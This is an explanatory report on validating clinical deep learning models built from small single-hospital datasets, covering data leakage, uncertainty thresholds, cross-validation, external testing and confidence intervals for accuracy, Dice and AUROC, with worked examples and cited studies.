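# Validating clinical deep learning models built on small datasets from one hospital: performance estimates, uncertainty thresholds and external testing

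## What a small dataset from one hospital is asked to show

A clinical deep learning model is a neural network that takes in data about a patient, most often a scan, and returns something a clinician can use, such as a probability of disease or an outline of an organ. Developers train it on past patients whose data experts have labeled with the right answer. Before anyone relies on the model, researchers have to find out how often it is wrong by running it on patients not used in training and comparing its output with the experts' labels. Many research groups train and test their models on a few dozen to a few hundred patients from their own hospital.

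Developers use a small dataset from one hospital to calculate two numbers. The first is a performance estimate, such as average accuracy on a finite set of test patients, which is used to estimate the model's unknown performance on all such patients. This average describes the model as a whole and gives little indication of whether its prediction for the next patient is badly wrong. Many newer systems therefore attach an uncertainty score to each prediction, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Staff accept predictions that score below a cut-off and flag those above it for human review. The second number is this cut-off, which is called a cohort-based threshold when developers compute it from a group of past patients and apply it to every future patient.

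### The same patients, used three ways

This report's running example is an invented hospital with scans from 120 patients. Its developers want a model that outlines one organ, a task called segmentation. They train the model on 72 patients, then use its errors and uncertainty scores on another 24, the threshold-setting set, to choose the uncertainty threshold. They leave the last 24 untouched until the final test. They call a prediction a failure if its Dice score, a measure of overlap between two outlines, is below 0.7.

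If one outline in ten is a failure, the developers should expect two or three failures among the 24 patients used to set the threshold. Those two or three patients would be their only evidence about the uncertainty scores of bad predictions.

A real project with much the same design is only a little larger. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, collected scans from 311 prostate cancer patients at their own institution in Texas. Their model sorts existing organ outlines into those that are acceptable and those that need revision. They used 249 patients for training, 31 for setting thresholds and 31 for testing. The performance estimate was 93.9% accuracy on the test patients. For each organ, they set an uncertainty threshold at the level where the model still caught 98% of the faulty outlines.

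For the prostate, that threshold was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 3.2% of test predictions above it would go to a clinician. The developers then required the model to catch every faulty prostate outline in the patients used to set the threshold, which lowered the threshold to 0.11 and raised the share for review to 33.9%. Catching the last 2% of faulty outlines in those 31 patients therefore increased the review workload about tenfold. The developers created the faulty outlines by shifting or distorting approved ones by about two pixels, so the figures may not hold for the mistakes that people and software make in a clinic.

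### Measures of performance

For a model that sorts patients into two groups, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model classifies as positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model classifies as negative. Both depend on the decision threshold, the probability above which a result counts as positive. The ADNEX model, for instance, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a surgeon who uses it needs a threshold above which to perform the more extensive operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that the usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a malignant tumour justifies. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.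 The sensitivity and specificity at a chosen threshold make up the model's operating point.

A decision threshold separates patients the model classifies as positive from those it classifies as negative, while an uncertainty threshold determines which predictions staff accept and which they check. A system can use both, and researchers may have to set both from one small dataset.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it can be high even when the probabilities are useless. Van Calster and colleagues point out that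 dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, yet even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

AUROC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. A model can have a good AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. By the end of that period, the average predicted risk was 7.6% but only 2.8% of patients died, while the AUROC showed no steady decline and stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Many papers, including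 Yan and colleagues', also use "calibration" to mean setting an uncertainty threshold, but the word does not have that meaning here.

The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the predicted and reference outlines each cover 100 pixels and 80 of those coincide, Dice is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.8. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The reference outline is itself somebody's judgement, though. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two experts who outline the same whole brain tumour often reach a Dice of only 0.74 to 0.85 with each other. If outlines scoring below 0.7 were counted as failures, that threshold would sit just below the experts' range. Organs with sharper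 edges would justify a higher threshold.

### Internal, external and local validation

Internal validation is testing on patients from the same source as the training patients. All three groups in the running example come from one hospital, so the final test is internal, even if the developers keep the last 24 patients strictly separate.

An external test applies the frozen model and its thresholds to patients from a source not used in development. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) also count tests on later patients from the original hospital, which they call temporal validation. Such tests can reveal changes over time, but much of the hospital's equipment and many of its practices stay the same, so this report does not count them as external.

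Local validation means testing a model at the hospital that intends to use it. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues make a similar point in *Targeted validation* (2022), a term they use for estimating performance in the intended population and setting. A model from Toronto that does well on patients in Lyon has passed an external test, but a hospital in Leeds that wants to buy it still has no local validation. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI included local validation in guidance they released in September 2025, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025).

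### Why the datasets are small and come from one place

Thymoma, a tumour of the thymus gland, is rare. In *Deep Learning-Assisted Detection and Classification of Thymoma Tumors in CT Scans*, Kılıç, Bıyıklı and colleagues (2025) found no comprehensive dataset of thymoma cases. Earlier thymoma models in their survey used data from 147, 174 and 230 patients.

A study of a common disease can still include few patients with the outcome it aims to predict. In *A Priori Prediction of Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Response in Breast Cancer*, Jang, Osapoetra and colleagues (2025) studied 177 patients at one Toronto hospital and tried to predict from scans whose tumours would disappear completely with chemotherapy before surgery. Only 37 patients had that outcome. Each test group was a random fifth of the patients and included about seven of those 37, so one more or one fewer correct prediction among them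 changed the sensitivity by about 14 percentage points.

Labelling is also slow. Brak and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 20 to 60 minutes or more to outline one brain MRI study. At that rate 120 patients take a specialist 40 to 120 hours, and disagreement between experts is a good reason to add a second reader, which takes more time. Privacy rules also keep hospitals from pooling their data. Yan and colleagues cannot publish their 311 patients' data because it contains sensitive personal information, though they will consider requests. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* acknowledges that such limits, which protect patients, also make it harder for outside groups to test a model independently.

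### How common single-site evaluation is

According to recent counts, only a minority of studies in most fields include external testing. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and laboratory values. An estimated 20.9% of the studies from 2025 and 2026 checked whether combining data helped at another site or in another population or setting. The median test set in those recent studies had 150 patients. None of the 177 studies evaluated its model prospectively, that is, on predictions made for patients as they came in. The largest improvement in the audit, a gain of 0.532 in AUROC, came from a study of 18 patients.

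Brak and colleagues found that 18.8% of 213 brain-tumour studies used external validation. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* covers 264 studies, of which 20 (7.6%) used external validation. The reviewers judged the sample too small for the model in 61.4% of the studies. In coronary imaging, *Review and Recommendations for using Artificial Intelligence in Intracoronary Optical Coherence Tomography* (2025) covers 35 papers, of which 29 used a single data source and only five had more than 100 patients.

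External validation is common in some areas of clinical AI. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports it in 69 of 91 studies (75.8%). The proportion depends on the field and very probably on each review's inclusion criteria, so no single percentage describes clinical AI as a whole.

Judging by public documents, products on the market have a somewhat better record. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 public summaries of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by July 2025. The share of summaries that mentioned testing at more than one site rose over the years from 20% to more than 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing stayed near 10%. The language model agreed with human readers about multi-site testing in 86% to 90% of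 cases, so the rise is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Device summaries often omit basic details of the studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Summaries included study locations for 18.4% of them, with a median of four sites, and a sample size for 46.7%, with a median of 300. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found a clinical performance study for 55.9% of 903 devices. For another 24.1%, the manufacturer stated that there had been none.

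Researchers who set uncertainty thresholds often acknowledge that results from a single data source don't show how a model will perform elsewhere. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a brain-tumour system that uses an uncertainty threshold to accept or flag scans. All its images came from one public source, and the paper states that its numbers describe "in-distribution behaviour and nothing more", meaning behaviour on data like the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports testing its segmentation component on 74 cases from the same collection as the training cases, and likewise does not call any of its results external validation.

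### Random error and systematic error

A dataset's small size and its origin in one hospital are separate problems with different remedies. They usually occur together, and authors tend to list them in one sentence of a limitations paragraph.

Random error comes from which patients happen to be in the sample. If the invented hospital had tested its model on a different 24 of its patients, the mean Dice would have been a little higher or lower. The threshold would also have moved if it had been set on 24 other patients. This error shrinks as patients are added, even if they all come from the same hospital. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes 96 patients instead of 24.

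Systematic error comes from features peculiar to the hospital, such as its scanner properties, acquisition protocols, and coding and documentation habits. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing medical AI, calls these "institutional artifacts". More patients from the same hospital share these features, so adding them makes the estimate more precise for that hospital, but the estimate may still be wrong for the next one.

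Jang and colleagues split their 177 patients at random ten times, trained and tested afresh each time, and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in any single split. As they acknowledge, it cannot fully account for "systematic biases inherent to a single-center dataset", because all ten splits use the same patients.

A study of hip fractures, described by Van Calster and colleagues in their 2023 paper, illustrates how such a bias can arise. Researchers trained a network on X-rays from several sites and tested it on a random portion of the same collection, 5,970 images from 2,256 patients. The AUROC was 0.78. When they matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, it dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much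 of the network's apparent skill had come from differences in who was scanned, on which machine and how urgently. With more than 2,000 patients in the test set, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A random split could not have exposed the problem, because the same links between scanner and fracture were present in both the training and test data.

Reviews of external tests give a rough size for the drop in performance at a new hospital. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 at outside sites, frequently in models trained at one centre. Of the fetal ultrasound studies in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), 27 (35%) included a test at a new centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 0.064. Part of such a drop may come from a careless data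 split that inflated the internal figure, rather than from the change of hospital.

Whether data from one hospital are biased depends on where the model will be used. If the hypothetical hospital uses its model only on its own patients, with the same scanners and the same staff drawing the reference outlines, its 120 patients are the right ones to test on, and the main problem is that there are so few of them. If a second hospital adopts the model together with its cut-off (threshold transfer), the second hospital's patients, equipment, disease frequency or labelling may differ from the first's (distribution shift). The mean Dice and the uncertainty threshold may then both be wrong for the second hospital, and nobody can work out by how much from the first hospital's data, even with 12,000 patients.

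## Splitting one hospital's data so that the estimate is not inflated

A test shows how a model will do on new patients only if no information about the test patients influenced the model or the choices developers made while building it. Such influence is called data leakage, and it usually makes the performance estimate too high. The usual sign is a score better than the task should allow, but leakage triggers no software warning, and developers often discover it only when the model does worse on new patients. Handling the data in a fixed order prevents most leakage.

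### Split by patient

One brain MRI contains dozens of slices, and many patients return for follow-up scans. If developers assign images to training and test sets at random, slices from one patient end up in both. Neighbouring slices look almost alike, so a network can label a test slice correctly because it resembles a training slice with the same label. Suppose each of the invented hospital's 120 patients has 20 slices, and 60% of all slices go into training at random. The chance that a test slice comes from a patient with no slices in training is 0.4 to the power of 19, less than one in ten million, so the test set would almost certainly contain no new patients.

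Developers should split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's images fall on the same side of the split, including later scans and, in eye studies, images of the other eye.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how much performance estimates rise when slices from the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. Using 3,064 slices from 233 patients, they trained four networks with all of each patient's slices in the same group, then again with slices assigned at random to groups of the same size and class mix. The random split raised balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for each tumour type, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%.

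The effect can be much larger. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease in which splitting slices at random inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets. In pathology, where developers cut one slide into many tiles, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites inflation of up to 41 points. The inflation is probably largest where the disease is hard to see, because the model can then find the right label much more easily by recognising the patient.

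A low score does not rule out leakage, though. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* split the data for its glioma-grading model by slice, yet the model's balanced accuracy was only 49.9%, no better than guessing.

### Remove near-duplicates

Splitting by patient fails if the same scan is archived under two patient numbers, or if someone has saved an altered copy. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, audited a public collection of 7,200 brain MRI images that its curator had described as free of duplicates. They gave each image a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the image is resized or re-saved, and compared the codes. Their first search linked 757 of the 1,600 test images to a copy in the training set. When they also compared mirrored and rotated versions, the number rose to 1,269, or 79%.

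A duplicate search can also flag images that are not duplicates. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, ran a similar hash at a common setting on a chest X-ray collection with no duplicates. It flagged 93% of the test images, because all chest X-rays look broadly alike. Developers should look at a sample of the matched pairs before they delete or regroup images.

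Vangala and colleagues also found that average balanced accuracy did not fall when they removed test images with near-copies, but this does not show that duplicates are harmless, because most of the remaining images were still leaked. They compared pixels and found near-copies for 28.8% of the same 1,600 test images, then removed those images and scored nine networks again. Their comparison did not look for mirrored copies, and 95.5% of the test images they could trace to a patient had another slice from that patient in training.

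Duong and colleagues instead retrained the networks after keeping each patient's images and all detected copies in the same group. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 3.6 points for networks they had fully retrained on the scans, and by up to 7.8 points for simpler classifiers built on fixed image features. The drop was concentrated in images that had a copy or another slice from the same patient in the earlier training groups, while accuracy on the other images barely changed. Deleting suspect images from a finished test is therefore a weak check, and developers have to split the data again and retrain.

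### When nobody knows which patient an image came from

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* uses the same 7,200 images, and its author found no patient identifiers in the filenames. An early version of the model reached 98.9% accuracy with a random split. When the author grouped near-identical images by perceptual hash and kept each group on one side of the split, accuracy fell to about 96%.

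The system's uncertainty score comes from Monte Carlo dropout. The network classifies each image 20 times, each time with a different random part of its units switched off, and the software averages the 20 sets of probabilities. The score is the entropy of that average, which is 0 when all the probability falls on one of the four classes and 2 when it is spread evenly. When the author set aside the 5% of test images with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 98.0%, so about half of the roughly 40 errors were among those 56 images.

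Two different slices from one patient could still end up in the training and test sets, and the hash, as described, did not account for mirrored copies. This affects the uncertainty scores as well as the accuracy. A network trained on some of a patient's slices tends to be both correct and confident on the others, which adds correct, low-entropy predictions to the test results. A cut-off that flags 5% of these test images may flag a much larger share of images from new patients, and more than 2% of the predictions it accepts for those patients may be wrong. The author acknowledges that the cut-off could look better than it is.

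Li and Oluwadare's experiment suggests that the distortion can be large. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. For ResNet50, it was 0.032 when each patient's slices were kept together and 0.003 when slices were split at random, so leakage made the error look about ten times smaller. The other three networks showed the same pattern. *DUET-Net*, another system that estimates uncertainty for brain tumour classifications, was also developed without patient identifiers, and its developers give the same warning about their calibration and uncertainty results.

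### Fit preprocessing on training patients only

Before training, developers often rescale intensities, fill in missing laboratory values and discard uninformative measurements. Each step uses numbers, such as a mean, computed from a group of patients. If that group includes the test patients, the training data carry information about them.

Rescaling with a mean from all 120 patients usually does little harm, but using all patients' outcomes to choose measurements can ruin a study. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 cases with 5,000 random measurements each, none related to the outcome, and kept the 100 that correlated best with it across all 50 cases. In cross-validation, a classifier using those 100 measurements had an average error of 3%, although its true error was 50%.

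A result inflated by data leakage looks like any other good result. One useful check is to shuffle the outcome labels among patients and rerun the whole pipeline, including the preprocessing. The AUROC should drop to about 0.5. If it stays well above that over repeated shuffles, information is leaking somewhere.

### Make every choice before opening the test set

Developers use patient data to choose between networks, decide when to stop training and set thresholds. Using the same patients for the final estimate would inflate it. Suppose the invented hospital has ten models that are all truly 80% accurate, and it picks the one that scores highest on the 24 test patients. If the models' errors were independent, the chosen model would score about 92% on those patients on average. Real models tend to get the same patients wrong, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

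Choosing an uncertainty threshold on the test images also inflates the estimate. The brain-tumour classifier in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, and 12 of those 18 were wrong. The author had no record of which images were used to choose the two thresholds and could not rule out that test images were among them. If they were, the result would be too favourable by an unknown amount.

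*Explainable DSC Perfusion Radiomics for Post-Treatment Glioblastoma Assessment* followed the right order, choosing preprocessing, measurements, model and threshold on 109 patients before running one locked test on the other 59. The researchers set aside about a third of the patients so that the test would include at least ten with the rarer diagnosis, which left 19 such patients for training. Smaller studies sometimes have no separate test set. *A Central-Vein-Sign-Aware Deep-Learning Pipeline for Lesion Detection and Automated CVS Assessment*, for example, used 41 of its 49 usable examinations for training and the other 8 for validation.

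A test set gives an unbiased estimate only once. If developers adjust the model after a disappointing result and test it again on the same patients, they are using those patients to choose the model and need new ones to estimate its performance.

### Hold-out, cross-validation and the bootstrap

The running example uses a single hold-out split, which leaves only 24 patients for the final test. Resampling methods make better use of the same 120 patients by training the model many times.

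In five-fold cross-validation, developers divide the patients into five groups of 24. They train on four groups, test on the fifth, and rotate until each group has been the test set once. If they also use those five scores to pick the best of several settings, the winning score is too high for the reason just given. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings with a second, inner cross-validation within each set of 96 training patients, so the outer group of 24 is not used to choose them.

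Bootstrap optimism correction starts with a model trained and tested on all 120 patients, whose score is too high. Developers draw 120 patients at random with replacement, train a new model on that sample, and score it on both the sample and the original 120. The sample score minus the score on the original 120 estimates how much the first model's score is inflated. Developers average this difference over a few hundred draws and subtract it from the first model's score.

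| Method | What it estimates | Patients tested | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | One trained model | 24 | 10, one per candidate setting |
| Five-fold cross-validation | Average model trained on 96 patients, settings fixed in advance | 120 | 5 |
| Nested cross-validation (5 outer and 4 inner groups) | The whole procedure, including the choice among 10 settings | 120 | 205 |
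| Optimism correction (200 draws) | The model trained on all 120 patients, settings fixed in advance | 120 | 201 |

Optimism correction suits small regression models better than deep networks. Each bootstrap draw contains about 63% of the original patients, so a model trained on that draw has already seen most of the people it is tested on. For example, a network that memorises its training patients perfectly and is 80% accurate on new ones scores 100% on the draw and about 93% on the original group (0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 80%). The method subtracts this 7-point difference from 100%, so the corrected estimate is 93%, well above the network's 80% accuracy on new patients.

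Five-fold cross-validation trains and tests five networks, but the hospital will normally use a sixth, trained on all 120 patients. The performance estimate therefore describes the training procedure. The final network still needs an uncertainty threshold suited to its own scores.

Cross-validation usually makes better use of a small dataset than a hold-out set. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that cross-validation predicted later test performance on medical images more accurately than a hold-out did, with the largest advantage in the smallest samples. Yet fewer than 14% of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare reported using it, according to an analysis cited in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026).

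### Why the spread across folds understates the uncertainty

In 2018 Gaël Varoquaux warned that accuracy measured on 100 samples could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and that the standard error across cross-validation folds greatly understated this. Papers often report cross-validation results as a mean and standard deviation across folds, and readers mistake a small deviation for precision.

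The folds are not independent, because they all come from the same 120 people and, in five-fold cross-validation, any two training groups share three quarters of their patients. For repeated random splits, Eve and colleagues give the variance of the average score over K splits as (σ² − τ)/K + τ, where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. The usual standard error, computed from the spread between splits, estimates only the first term. The second term, τ, stays the same however many splits the developers run.

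Nadeau and Bengio (2003) approximate τ, the covariance between the scores from two splits, as the test fraction times σ², the variance of the score from one split. Under this approximation, with a 20% test group and five splits, the variance of the mean score is 0.36σ². The usual formula, which treats the splits as independent, gives 0.16σ², so the standard error is a third too small. With 20 splits, it is less than half its true size.

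Repeating the splits is still worthwhile. The 2003 approximation implies that, with a 20% test group, repeated splits can never make the estimate more precise than a single test set five times as large would. Eve and colleagues found that 20 splits on pathology images and on text sometimes matched a single test set about 11 times as large, though the benefit was smaller in simulations with 100 or fewer labelled cases.

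Researchers can also mistake chance differences between folds for meaningful ones. In *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026), the mean Dice for tumours ranged from 0.487 to 0.654 across the folds of 131 CT scans. The researchers got the same spread when they reassigned the 131 scores to folds at random, so the folds differed because some had harder patients by chance.

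### A careful study at one hospital

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A prediction model for platinum-resistant recurrence of ovarian cancer*, followed most of these rules. They studied 214 patients at Renji Hospital in Shanghai, 87 of whom had a recurrence within six months of their last platinum chemotherapy. They used nested cross-validation with five outer and four inner groups and kept all of a patient's images together. They used only training patients to decide how to scale the data, how to fill in missing values and which measurements to keep. The five outer AUROCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.96 and a reported 95% interval of 0.95 to 0.97.

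The researchers took the agreement between folds as a sign of stability. But with about 17 recurrences in each outer group, a standard approximation suggests that chance alone should spread the AUROCs by about 0.03, roughly three times the spread they report. For all 214 patients, the same approximation gives an interval of about 0.93 to 0.99 for the AUROC.

Two other details make the estimate less reliable. The paper also describes a 7:2:1 split and a separate 20% hold-out, without explaining how they fit with the nested design. Part of the model also draws on a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts, that includes case records and follow-up data from the same hospital. The paper describes no step to keep test patients' records out of the graph. Removing the graph lowered the AUROC to 0.90, so any leak could have inflated the reported result.

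Even a flawless version would measure performance only at Renji Hospital, because every outer group comes from there. Zhao and colleagues expect the AUROC to fall by 0.10 to 0.15 at another hospital, to between 0.81 and 0.86. They base that range on general experience with other models because they have no outside data yet.

### Report several random seeds

Two training runs on identical patients give different networks, because a random seed sets the starting weights, the order of the training images and the units that dropout switches off. A single run may therefore score well by luck. In Li and Oluwadare's first run with randomly split slices, ResNet50 was 0.4 points ahead of DenseNet121, another network. With two other training seeds, it was 0.4 points behind. Developers should run at least five seeds and report the mean and range rather than the best run.

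Uncertainty scores can vary much more between training runs than accuracy. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* gives results for five seeds, and two of its ResNet-50 runs had the same accuracy, 96.5%. The error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 0.3% in one and 2.0% in the other. A hospital installs only one network, so developers should check that network's uncertainty scores and set its threshold from them.

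Training with more random seeds does not make up for having few patients. Eve and colleagues separate the error that changes from run to run from the error that depends on which patients are in the test set. Repeated training on a fixed split reduces only the first. If the invented hospital trains 50 networks and averages their scores, it has still tested them on the same 24 patients.

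## Putting an interval around the performance estimate

Suppose the invented hospital runs its frozen model on the 24 patients it kept for the final test, and 22 of the outlines are acceptable, with a Dice of at least 0.7. The performance estimate is 22/24, or 0.92. Because that figure depends partly on chance, the developers should also report a range of plausible values for the true proportion, usually a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times with new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true proportion.

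For 22 out of 24, the interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.98, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about one patient in fifty to one in four. If the hospital had tested 240 patients and 220 outlines were acceptable, the estimate would still be 0.92, but the interval would run from about 0.875 to 0.945. Both intervals reflect only random error, so the true value at another hospital could lie well outside them.

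### Proportions

Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the share of acceptable outlines are all proportions, estimated as p = x/n for x successes among n patients. The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 22 out of 24 it gives 0.81 to 1.03, but a proportion can't exceed 1. For 24 out of 24 it gives 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's performance.

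The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, it is

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

The part before the ± sign is the proportion after adding about four imaginary patients, half successes and half failures. In the running example it is (22 + 1.92) / (24 + 3.84) = 0.859. The part after the sign is 0.118, so the interval runs from 0.741 to 0.977. For 24 out of 24, the Wilson interval runs from 0.86 to 1.

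Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value, which is called their coverage. The simulations were about text classifiers, but the arithmetic of right and wrong answers is the same for scans. When the true proportion was 0.95, only 66% of Wald intervals contained it with 20 test cases, and only 40% with 10. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually close to 95% and never fell below 89%.

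For sensitivity, n is the number of patients who have the condition, which may be far smaller than the test set. Jang and colleagues' test groups each had about seven patients whose tumours had disappeared. If a model identified five of those seven, the sensitivity would be 0.71, with a Wilson interval of 0.36 to 0.92.

Anglin also calculated how many cases a 95% interval of a given size requires, using the Agresti-Coull method, a simpler relative of Wilson's that gives similar results:

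| True proportion | Within ±0.10 | Within ±0.05 | Within ±0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 |

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within ±0.05, developers need 145 patients with the condition. If one patient in five has it, they need to test 725 patients, more than many single-hospital studies have for training and testing together. The same calculation applies to external tests.

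### Dice and AUROC

The interval around a mean Dice score depends on how much the score varies between patients. If the 24 test patients have a mean Dice of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the mean is 0.10/√24 = 0.020. Because the standard deviation is estimated from so few patients, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.07, from Student's t distribution, instead of 1.96. The interval is 0.84 ± 0.042, or about 0.80 to 0.88.

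Many papers would report this result as 0.84 ± 0.10. The 0.10 is the standard deviation, which describes how much the outlines' scores vary from patient to patient. It does not shrink as the test set grows, so it is not a confidence interval.

*How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) surveyed one leading journal's 2022 papers on 3D segmentation. The independent test sets had a median of 21 cases. At that size, the confidence interval for the mean Dice would be about 9 to 10 points wide on a 100-point scale, by the paper's estimate. Only three of the 21 papers with an independent test set reported a confidence interval or standard error.

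For the median Dice or the AUROC, developers can use the percentile bootstrap. As in optimism correction, they draw patients at random with replacement, here 24 from the 24 test patients. They calculate the measure on that sample and repeat the process several thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Resampling patients leaves the network and its predictions unchanged, so the computation takes seconds. If a sample contains no patient with the condition, the AUROC is undefined and the developers have to discard that sample.

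### How well the methods work in small samples

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the common interval methods on 12 segmentation and 12 classification tasks, using results from 19 trained models per task (456 combinations of model and task). Checking coverage requires knowing a model's true performance, which is unknown for real patients, so they fitted a smooth distribution to each model's real results and treated it as the truth. They drew 10,000 artificial test sets from each distribution at each of several sizes between 10 and 250 patients, calculated the intervals, and counted how many contained the true value. For some classification measures, they tested sizes up to 5,000 patients, with fewer draws.

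With 10 patients, the t interval for the mean Dice had 92.5% coverage, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. For accuracy, the Wilson interval had almost 95% coverage, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap. These advantages mostly disappeared between 25 and 50 patients.

Two variants of the bootstrap are less reliable than the percentile version. The "basic" bootstrap had the worst coverage in most settings. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) did well for means but failed for medians, where its coverage fell as the test set grew. BCa is the default in the Python library SciPy, so a researcher who uses the default settings to compute an interval around a median Dice may get a misleading one.

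Anglin is more critical of the percentile bootstrap for proportions than André and colleagues are. In Anglin's simulations, the bootstrap's coverage at a true proportion of 0.95 rarely reached 95%, even with more than 100 cases. André and colleagues saw a meaningful gap between the bootstrap and Wilson intervals only with fewer than 25 cases. But they report the median over many models, some of them weak, and the bootstrap performs worst when a model makes very few errors. Developers can avoid having to settle this disagreement by using Wilson intervals for every proportion.

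| Measure | Suitable interval | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, share of acceptable outlines | Wilson or Agresti-Coull | Wald |
| Mean Dice | t interval below about 50 patients, then t, BCa or percentile bootstrap | Basic bootstrap |
| Median Dice | Percentile bootstrap | BCa |
| AUROC | BCa in small samples, otherwise percentile bootstrap | Basic bootstrap |

No method in the table gives reliable intervals when the test set has too few cases of the rarer class. In André and colleagues' test sets of 50, most of the worst interval failures involved unbalanced classes. In one task, only 2% of the images belonged to the rarer class, so a test set of 50 contained one such image on average. For one model, only 8% of the nominal 95% intervals for balanced accuracy contained the true value. In segmentation, the failures usually came from a few extremely bad outlines,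 which a small test set may not include.

### How many patients a narrow interval takes

The width of the interval depended much more on the performance measure than on which of the better methods was used for computing it. For an interval 0.05 wide in the median scenario, André and colleagues needed about 250 patients for the mean Dice and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy. For the AUROC, 1,000 were not enough. For an interval 0.1 wide, they typically needed about 50 patients in segmentation and 250 in classification.

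They attribute the difference to the amount of information in each case, since a classification is either right or wrong, whereas a Dice score summarises thousands of pixels. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) had already reported that segmentation needs smaller test sets, and that simple formulas are a reasonable guide to their size. Estimating a mean takes roughly (3.92 × standard deviation / interval width)² patients. With a standard deviation of 0.10, an interval 0.05 wide takes about 61 patients. With a standard deviation of 0.20, it takes about 246, so a figure of 250 probably reflects tasks where the Dice score varies a lot between patients. A quarter of the segmentation cases needed fewer than 50.

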